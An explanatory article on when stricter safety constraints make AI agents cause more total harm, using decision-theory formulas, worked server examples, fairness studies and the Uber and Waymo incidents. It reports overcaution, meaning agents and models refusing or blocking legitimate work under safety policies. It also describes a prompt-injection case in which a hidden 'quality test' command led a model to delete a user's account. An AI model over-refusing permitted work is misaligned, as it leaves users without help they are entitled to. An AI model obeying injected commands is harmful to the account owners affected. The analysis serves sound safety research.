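# When stricter safety constraints on an AI agent cause worse outcomes

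## What a stricter rule changes, and how to count harm

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might call other programs, edit records, send messages, pay invoices or disconnect machines from a network. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, whether an engineer wrote that rule or training produced it. Developers usually add *constraints*, which are rules that limit what the agent may do whatever its goal, and they often make them stricter after an accident. A stricter constraint usually makes the kind of harm that prompted it rarer. But it also changes when the agent acts, in which cases and for whom, and harm can follow from the actions it no longer takes, sometimes enough to increase the total harm.

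Four kinds of constraint on agents are common. A *confidence threshold* lets the agent act only when its estimated probability of being right reaches a set figure. A *refusal rule* bars whole classes of request. A *confirmation rule* requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. A *cost limit*, which comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), caps the total amount of some measured harm that a policy may cause. Developers can put such rules into the agent's instructions, train them into the model, or enforce them from outside, for instance with a *shield* that replaces actions flagged as unsafe before they take effect.

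Every rule that blocks actions needs a *fallback*, which is what the agent does instead: stop, wait, refuse, or hand the matter to a person. *Abstention* means not taking an available action, and *coverage* is the share of cases in which the agent acts. Tightening a rule generally lowers coverage and sends more cases to the fallback, so the outcome depends a good deal on how the fallback handles them.

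### Reversals and lost usefulness

A *reversal* is a case in which tightening a constraint raises total harm. A stricter agent usually gets less done, but an unfinished task may waste no more than an afternoon of someone's time. This loss of usefulness becomes a reversal only when leaving the work undone allows more harm than the rule prevents.

Most complaints about over-caution show only that the agent became less useful. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 144 simulated jobs in personnel administration and server operations. In 120 hazardous jobs, the agent lacked an input, check or authorisation it needed, while in the other 24, the authorised jobs, the user had supplied it. With a safety policy in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, blocked 83.3% of the hazardous jobs, up from 53.3%.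 However, it carried out only 4.2% of the authorised jobs (one job), down from 79.2% (19 jobs).

The experiment can't show a reversal, however terrible this result looks, because it doesn't measure how much harm either kind of failure does. In the sample, 36 more hazardous jobs were stopped and 18 more legitimate ones went undone, so total harm would have risen only if an undone job did more than twice the damage of a hazardous one. The mix of cases matters just as much, and real traffic is presumably not five-sixths hazardous, as the sample was. If one request in a hundred were hazardous, the same rates would produce a reversal once a blocked legitimate job did more than about 1/250 of the harm of a hazardous action. Caution also didn't require losing so much legitimate work, because a check outside the model, on the tool call itself, blocked 90.0% of the hazardous jobs and let 91.7% of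 the authorised ones through.

The same gap exists in research on *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests that the rule wasn't meant to block. XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, measure how often a model refuses, but some refusals do more harm than others. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, a benchmark of clinical questions, objects that penalties for over-refusal count declining to tell a joke the same as declining to triage a patient.

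The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a case closer to a true reversal. Developers had trained a model to reject prompt injections, which are commands that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The model rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But when a hidden command told it to delete a user's account as part of a quality test, it did so in 78% of such attacks, because the request contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger. The base model, which lacked this training, refused. Here the harm itself rose, at least for this class of attack. Whether total harm rose depends on how common such attacks are.

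Showing that a stricter rule made outcomes worse requires counting both the harm it prevented and the harm it caused, and most tests of agents don't do this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, of which 24 measure only safety, and few weight scores by severity. Compliance with a rule is a poor substitute for measuring harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two, giving the example of an agent that breaks a rule by changing a booking without checking the caller's identity, but harms nobody because the caller is the rightful owner. Harm can also build up while an agent follows every rule. *ATBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, does list inaction and missed opportunities among its harms.

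Gringras scores the two kinds of harm separately on 60 clinical scenarios, using a scale from 0 to 3 for harm in what the model writes and one from 0 to 4 for harm in what it leaves out. Claude Opus averaged 0.16 on the first and 0.79 on the second. A test with only the first scale would have found very little harm. However, the two scales have no common unit, Gringras wrote the scenarios to set safety training against clinical need, and the study compares different models rather than looser and stricter versions of the same one. The results therefore show that a model can score low on harm in what it writes and still do harm through what it leaves out, but not that stricter rules caused the omissions.

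### A smaller set of policies

The mathematics of cost limits makes clear why tightening can leave that second kind of harm free to grow. In the standard formulation, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out and *CSPO* (2026) still uses, a policy π has an expected reward J(π) and an expected accumulated cost J_C(π), where C is whatever harm the designers chose to measure. With a limit d, the allowed policies are

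Π_d = {π : J_C(π) ≤ d},

and the agent should use the one with the highest reward among them. Lower the limit from d to d′ and some policies drop out, while none come in. The new set lies inside the old one.

If training succeeds, measured harm is now at most d′. The best reachable reward is the same as before or lower. Total harm is J_C(π) + U(π), where U is the harm that C omits. The tighter limit caps J_C but not U, and the highest-reward policy still allowed may have a much larger U than the agent's old policy. The other kinds of rule work the same way, since each removes policies from the allowed set.

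If a reward counted every harm at its proper weight and nothing else, the best of the policies allowed before tightening would cause the least total harm available, and removing policies could only leave that total unchanged or raise it. Constraints are useful because real rewards leave things out and real agents misjudge their situation. Tightening a constraint therefore helps when the policies it removes are worse than the ones the agent turns to instead, and we can't tell whether they are just from the fact that fewer policies are allowed.

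### Harm as a function of the threshold

For a confidence threshold the trade can be worked out exactly. Suppose each case reaches the agent with a probability p that acting is right. Let f(p) be the density of cases at p, a(p) the expected harm if the agent acts, and m(p) the expected harm if the rule blocks the action and the fallback takes over. The agent acts when p is at least t. Total harm is then

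H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ m(p) f(p) dp + ∫ₜ¹ a(p) f(p) dp.

Now raise t slightly, by dt. Only the cases between t and t + dt change hands, and there are f(t) dt of them. Each one sheds the harm of acting, a(t), and takes on the harm of the fallback, m(t). Hence

H′(t) = f(t) [m(t) − a(t)].

Tightening the rule helps as long as the case right at the threshold turns out better under the fallback. Once that case turns out worse, each further tightening adds harm. The formula doesn't include how safe the agent's actions are on average or how many accidents the rule has already prevented. It also leaves out delay, because it treats each case as one decision at one moment.

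A monitor that tracks only the harm from the agent's own actions measures the second integral. The derivative of that integral is −f(t) a(t), which is never positive, so each tightening appears to reduce harm or leave it unchanged.

Designers also rule out a reversal by assumption when they treat the fallback as harmless (m = 0). *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a study of agents that may decline to act while learning, notes a growing body of work that assumes a safe fallback action. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot that can stand still in an empty room, but much less so for an agent on a hospital ward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that compares acting with abstaining. It estimates how much an action raises the log-odds of specific harms relative to abstaining, and blocks the output if the increase exceeds a limit. An action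 that prevents more of those harms than it causes would get through. However, the comparison covers only the harms that somebody has specified, and a blocked output can again trigger a "safe fallback policy" whose safety needs its own argument.

When there are just two ways to go wrong, the break-even point is a simple fraction. Let a wrong action cost c_wrong and a missed one cost c_missed. Acting at confidence p costs (1 − p) c_wrong on average, and doing nothing costs p c_missed. The two are equal at

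t* = c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_missed).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of the formula in which correct decisions can also have costs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the formula for language models. It scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, so the best confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ).

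### Four hundred servers

In an example with invented figures, an agent guards a company's servers and can quarantine one, cutting it off from the network, when there are signs of an intrusion. It receives 400 alerts, 100 each with intrusion probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, and these probabilities are accurate. A wrong quarantine causes 1 unit of harm through downtime, and a missed intrusion causes 9 units.

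| Rule | Servers in quarantine | Share of quarantines that are wrong | Harm from wrong quarantines | Harm from missed intrusions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 400 | 50% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 300 | 35% | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 200 | 17.5% | 35 | 315 | 350 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 100 | 5% | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Never act | 0 | none | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

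As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the harm from wrong quarantines falls from 105 to 35 to 5. Anyone responsible for false alarms would welcome this, but total harm rises from 150 to 350 to 950.

The break-even threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so blocking increases total harm when the probability p that the agent is right is above 0.1. Blocking a group of 100 servers changes the total by 100 × (9p − (1 − p)) = 100 × (10p − 1), which is −50 for the group at p = 0.05, +200 at 0.3 and +600 at 0.7. Each further step in strictness causes more harm and prevents less, because it blocks cases in which the agent was more likely to be right.

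A company can end up with a threshold of 0.9 without choosing it deliberately. It might simply require that at most 5% of quarantines be wrong, and the table shows which threshold achieves that. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) analyses rules of this form, which cap the error rate among accepted cases and then maximise the share of cases accepted. It proves that the best strategy is again a threshold on risk. But the cap determines that threshold, regardless of the harm from abstaining.

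In the top row, acting on every alert results in a total harm of 200. A threshold of 0.1 reduces that by 50, so an agent with no threshold would do better with some caution. Many agents seem to start with too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on cases that called for action and cases that called for restraint, and all but one, Claude Opus 4.7, leaned toward acting at the expense of restraint. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models kept answering even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward, though their stated confidence remained stable. For agents like these, the first tightening of the rule may well reduce total harm. The account predicts only that tightening stops helping at the break-even point, and that the count of wrong actions doesn't show when this happens.

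The agent didn't cause the intrusions, but the choice of threshold doesn't depend on whether it is to blame for missing them. Elkan points out that one can measure costs from any baseline as long as it stays fixed. If the baseline is inaction, a missed intrusion counts as 0 and a stopped one as −9. The totals for the thresholds 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1,650, −1,450 and −850, with the same gaps of 200 and 600 between them. Entering 0 for both would be a mistake, because stopping an intrusion would then count the same as missing it.

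Elkan's example is a well-known German loan dataset. Its published cost table assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, although a refused loan brings in the same cash either way. The server table has similar zeros because it scores each decision relative to the best possible one for that alert. This doesn't distort comparisons between thresholds on the same 400 alerts, but it would mislead someone comparing this month's alerts with last month's.

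### The price of the fallback

In the server example the fallback is to do nothing, and its harm grows with p. If the agent instead hands the case to a person, the harm may be roughly the same each time. Chow's rule, the oldest result on the subject, covers this case. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked on machines that recognise printed characters. In his 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the machine can reject a character and send it for a rescan or manual inspection. The best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely reading falls below a threshold. If an error counts as a harm of 1 and a rejection as a harm of r, then a(p) = 1 − p and m(p) = r, and the threshold is 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class case. With r = 0.2, the machine chooses a class when that class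 has a probability above 0.8, and it makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96.

Chow also observed that errors rarely fall by one for each case rejected, because some of the rejected answers would have been correct. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write the error and rejection rates as integrals over the density of confidence. Differentiating these integrals shows that, at a confidence threshold t, each additional rejection removes 1 − t errors on average. Avoiding one error therefore takes two rejections at a threshold of 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) gives the same relation as the slope of Chow's error-reject curve.

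Suppose the server agent can pass an alert to an analyst who is always right, and each alert passed on counts as 0.5 units of harm. The break-even threshold for acting rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Total harm is now 155 at a threshold of 0.1, 135 at 0.5 and 155 at 0.9. For the same agent, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 now reduces harm, whereas it more than doubled harm when the fallback was inaction.

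An agent may also have several fallbacks to choose from. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing. Comparing the expected value of these options gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. With the server figures, the thresholds are about 0.056 and 0.5. The agent ignores the 0.05 group, asks about the 0.3 group and quarantines the rest, for a total of 130, lower than with any single threshold. Horvitz adds that the thresholds should change with circumstances. For example, the program should act on weaker evidence when a user is rushed, because failing to help is then worse. Similarly, if an attack on the payroll system raises the harm from an intrusion from 9 to 99, the break-even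 threshold for the server agent without an analyst falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so a fixed threshold that was about right on an ordinary day can be ten times too high.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

All of this assumes that p is accurate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as a language model's always are.

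In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the analysis to language-model agents that either implement a decision or escalate it to a person. If escalating has a labour cost c_ℓ and an error has a cost c_w, they prove that 1 − c_ℓ/c_w is the only confidence threshold that minimises expected cost, which is Chow's rule in different notation. They also prove that a constant bias μ in the agent's confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. For example, an agent that is 0.1 too confident under a threshold of 0.9 behaves like an accurate one under a threshold of 0.8.

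They then tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded the accuracy at which it switched from escalating to acting. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, which implies they would escalate more often than not even when certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted this threshold. The same written rule therefore acts on a different starting threshold in each model, and making it stricter could correct one agent but move another's threshold well past break-even.

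The direction of the bias also matters for the servers. With the correct threshold of 0.1, an agent that reports intrusion probabilities 0.25 too low quarantines none of the servers in the 0.3 group. Total harm is then 350 instead of 150, and raising the threshold increases it further. An agent that reports the probabilities 0.25 too high quarantines every server, for a total harm of 200, and a stricter threshold of 0.35 brings the total back to 150. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. In those cases, the right correction would be a threshold somewhat higher than the harms alone imply.

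## Higher confidence thresholds: fewer actions, later actions

If an agent sees each case only once, a higher confidence threshold makes it act on fewer cases. If it can gather more evidence first, it may still act on most of them, but later. The break-even threshold accounts for the drop in the number of actions but not for the delay. It also treats all cases with the same confidence alike, so it doesn't show who loses when the agent acts on fewer cases.

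### Which cases drop out

Researchers usually study the first effect through *selective classification*, in which a model assigns an input to a class only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ. Its selective accuracy, the share of those assignments that are correct, usually rises with τ.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) asked in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* whether everyone shares in that improvement. They trained ordinary models on five datasets, each with a misleading cue that usually accompanies the right answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model meant to detect hair colour can rely on gender instead. They grouped the examples by their combination of right answer and cue, and followed the group for which the model was least accurate before it abstained on any examples.

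| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as τ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background of the photo | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | Chest drain or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

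Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI the worst group also improved, from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, but the next-worst group improved more, from 77% to 95%. Such disparities could matter in practice. In the X-ray data, the worst group tends to be patients who have fluid around the lung but no drain, and they may not have been treated yet.

The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin. A case's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. At threshold τ the model answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of at most x, selective accuracy is

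A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Raising τ removes cases from the middle of this distribution outwards, so accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how quickly the two tails thin out. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions, accuracy moves in only one direction as τ rises if the distribution is left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. Every increase in τ then raises accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers every case, and lowers it otherwise.

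The reason is simplest to see when τ is larger than the distance between zero and the mean μ. By symmetry, the odds of a right answer are then F(2μ − τ)/F(−τ), and raising τ moves both points left by the same amount. Because F is log-concave, this shift reduces it by a larger proportion at the point further left. That point is −τ when μ is above zero, so the probability of a wrong answer falls faster and the odds improve, whereas when μ is below zero the probability of a right answer falls faster and the odds get worse.

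In an invented example, two groups of cases have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1. The first group contains 90% of cases and has a mean margin of 1. The second contains the other 10% and has a mean margin of −0.5.

| Threshold τ | Large group: coverage | Large group: accuracy | Small group: coverage | Small group: accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 31% | 79% |
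| 1 | 52% | 96% | 38% | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 16% | 99% | 7% | 9% | 95% |

Someone who watched only the last column would be pleased, while the small group's accuracy drops from 31% to 9%.

However, a group's accuracy can fall without harm rising, because a higher threshold only removes actions, both right and wrong. For every 100 people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes 38 wrong actions and 24 right ones in the small group, and 14 wrong and 34 right in the large group. If a missed right action does as much harm as a wrong one, the change helps the small group and hurts the large one, the opposite of what the accuracy figures suggest. Jones and colleagues measured only accuracy and left the harm from abstaining to future work. Their result is most worrying where people trust the answers more because the average has improved, since each answer the small group still gets is then more likely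 to be wrong and less likely to be checked.

Even a group whose accuracy rises can fall further behind. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of cases in most groups and 25% in the worst one. A condition derived by Jones and colleagues implies that the worst group can match the accuracy it would have under a rule that spreads abstentions evenly only if barely confident cases are at least five times as common in it as elsewhere. In their simulations, groups rarely met this condition. When they instead trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, accuracy in the worst groups rose with the threshold at close to the rate under the even rule. This method needs group labels during training.

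### Right answers that never reach the threshold

Newer studies also count the right actions that a threshold blocks. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models that return a probability for each possible answer, using 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. Software handled requests that met a confidence threshold of 0.9 and passed the rest to a person. All three models handled a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly identified a question about the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the threshold blocked the correct answer in the last two.

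Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of this. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average. Yao and colleagues also give a formula for the share of all requests that are right but blocked:

accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate among handled requests).

For gpt-6-luna in English this is 78% − 59% × 0.949, or 22%. In Swahili it is 32%. The models made few errors on the requests they did handle, at most 8.2% in any language, so monitoring errors would have revealed little wrong. In a smaller exploratory test, nine languages had detectably lower coverage than English at a threshold of 0.7, and 35 did at 0.95. Blocked requests go to a person here, so they cause a delay and some extra work. The study doesn't quantify that harm, but with a worse fallback, the same pattern would mean that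 speakers of some languages bear most of it.

The choice of confidence score can change which cases a model declines to answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares scores in three models that match images to text. On Waterbirds, scoring by the margin between the top two classes left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Scoring by the top class alone cut that gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects in six contexts, the same change raised errors in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, it did no better than mixing random noise into the original score. The paper also proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership, a condition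 that is hard for any real score to meet.

A designer might instead set a separate threshold for each group to give them all the same error rate, but coverage would then differ between groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) keeps every group within an error limit, and notes that groups with structurally high error rates will get fewer answers as a result. When Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold to a 5% error rate in each language, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average for the other languages. Translating the requests into English first worked better at the common threshold of 0.9, reducing the gap to about one point on requests answered correctly both ways.

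A threshold that works in one language may also fail in another. In *XDecideBench* (2026), thresholds that held errors to about 5% in English allowed error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French on a test of sentence logic. On requests to an assistant, the error rate stayed close to the target but coverage fell sharply, with one model accepting 46.8% of decisions in English and 10.8% in Swahili. The same threshold can therefore be too loose in one setting and too strict in another, and nobody can tell which from the English results alone.

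### Wrong levels and poor rankings

The server agent's probabilities were 0.25 too high or too low, an error that moving the threshold or rescaling the scores can correct. Confidence scores can also rank cases poorly, with wrong answers scoring as high as right ones. This is much worse for a threshold rule, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports confidence scores that were too high overall but still useful for ranking problems. A model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7% over 87 problems, but it solved nine (10.3%). In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate, counting ties as half. A threshold of 0.8 would have kept nine problems, of which the model solved three, while a user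 who took 0.8 literally would have expected at least seven. The threshold would also have excluded six of the nine problems the model solved.

Coding agents' confidence scores can be poor even at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model to judge each finished piece of work. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the judge expected success 73% of the time, but the true rate was 35%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. The chance that a successful attempt outscored a failed one was between 51% and 58%, where a coin toss gives 50%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, but judged their scores good enough for ranking. Waiting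 for better models may not solve the problem, because *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones aren't always better calibrated.

If ranking actions by confidence doesn't help separate right from wrong ones, a threshold blocks both in the proportions in which they occur. In the earlier example of 400 servers, half of the alerts were real intrusions, and blocking action on the 100 least suspicious alerts reduced total harm by 50 units. If the ranking were uninformative, those 100 would be a random draw containing about 50 intrusions, and blocking action on them would add 400 units of harm. Every tightening of the threshold would increase harm, so no intermediate threshold would be better than always acting.

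Instructions to be careful can have much the same effect. When Kaddour and colleagues told the judging agent to look for bugs, its estimates fell. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 0.11 on working code and 0.12 on broken code, so the agent became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on broken code than on working code, but with so few tasks the differences could be chance.

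Poor ranking can also make a strict error limit almost impossible to meet. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in 16 African languages. The models ranked their answers well in English (82% on the pairwise measure) but poorly in the African languages (60%). If a model had to keep to its English error rate, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Rescaling the confidence scores made them better calibrated but left that share unchanged. Part of the shortfall comes from the models' lower accuracy in these languages, which no threshold can change.

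### How late the action comes

So far the agent has had one look at each case, but many agents can look again. For example, a security agent can watch a server for another minute, and a car can take another sensor reading. Under a stricter threshold, these agents take longer to decide but decide more accurately.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much time. His *sequential probability ratio test* decides between two hypotheses, say that a server is under attack or that it isn't. Each observation is somewhat more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and the logarithm of that ratio goes onto a running total. The test stops when the total gets far enough from zero in either direction. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the total is simply the log-odds, so stopping at an error rate e means waiting until the total reaches

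ln((1 − e)/e)

on one side or the other. This is a confidence threshold of 1 − e.

Let D be the average evidence per observation, meaning how far the total moves towards the truth each time. When the test stops, the total stands at the right boundary with probability 1 − e and at the wrong one with probability e, so on average it has moved (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) in the right direction. Dividing by the speed gives the expected number of observations:

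N ≈ (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) / D.

The formula assumes independent observations and leaves out the small distance by which the last one overshoots the boundary. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so an agent that gathers evidence less efficiently will take longer than the formula gives.

Suppose D = 0.5, an error costs 100 and each observation of delay costs 1.

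| Confidence required | Error rate e | Expected observations | Expected cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5.3 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 13.9 |

Total harm is lowest at about 97.7% confidence. Above that threshold, the agent makes fewer errors but total harm rises, and at 99.9% it is slightly higher than at 90%. Once errors are rare, each further tenfold reduction takes about 4.6 more observations here (ln 10 divided by D) but removes only a tenth as many errors as the one before. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% reduces the harm from errors by 0.9 and increases the harm from delay by 4.8.

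The best threshold also depends heavily on how urgent the case is. If waiting for each observation adds 10 to the loss, as when an intruder is already copying files, the best threshold falls to about 75%, with a total loss of 36. The previous best threshold, 97.7%, now gives a loss of about 74, which is worse than the 50 from tossing a coin immediately.

All this assumes that waiting brings new evidence. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.47, but its ability to tell successes from failures stayed near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern, and it told successes from failures best at the first checkpoint. In Wald's terms, D was close to zero, and a rule that made such an agent keep checking until it was sure would delay it and prevent few errors.

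### With a deadline

So far, we have assumed that waiting for each additional observation adds the same amount of harm. Often, waiting does almost no harm until a deadline, after which it is too late to act because the money has left the account or the car has reached the pedestrian. The harm from a strict threshold then comes from cases where the agent is still undecided at the deadline.

If the same evidence is normally distributed and the deadline comes after eight observations, the running total at the deadline averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A threshold of 99.9% requires a total of 6.9. At most about 21% of cases reach it by the deadline, and the rest go to the fallback. If the fallback is to carry on as though nothing were wrong, the agent fails to respond to roughly four in five real dangers. An agent that took all eight observations and then acted on the more likely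 hypothesis would be wrong in only 7.9% of cases.

Under a deadline, the required confidence should fall as time runs out. At the last moment, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it should act whenever its confidence is above the one-shot break-even threshold. One observation earlier, waiting still has some value, so the threshold should be a little higher. The same reasoning applies to each earlier observation. A fixed threshold that is about right when there is plenty of time will therefore be too strict at the end.

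### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. Its software included a rule that delayed action to gain more certainty, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

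Uber called the rule "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.

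If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to its limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. A separate design choice ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe.

The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. This was equivalent to resetting the running total in Wald's test to zero. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began the one-second pause. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was doing 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel.

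The pause did its harm in combination with the ban on braking to soften a crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph. Even without the pause, it would not have braked hard, because it could no longer avoid the crash within its limits. Removing only the pause would have brought the alert and the gentle slowdown forward by a second. The NTSB criticised the pause and the ban together. It accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but found that the design reduced safety.

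The NTSB instead named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again only in the last second. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against the inattention that comes with watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited two other contributing factors. The pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

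Uber had also weakened its own fallback. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the emergency braking on and its sensors working ideally. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

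Calling the pause a reversal would require weighing this death against the needless emergency stops that the pause prevented, since such stops can also hurt people. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to false alarms. After the fatal crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps and then removed it, allowed the cars to brake hard to make a crash less severe, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for hazards that weren't there, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

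## Waiting for a person to confirm

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's robotaxis were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. This normally took seconds. That evening, so many cars sent requests at once that some were left standing at intersections, blocking the traffic behind them.

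Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The first dark signals appeared at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm, sent cars back to their depots or had them park, and resumed service the next day. Despite the delays, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later.

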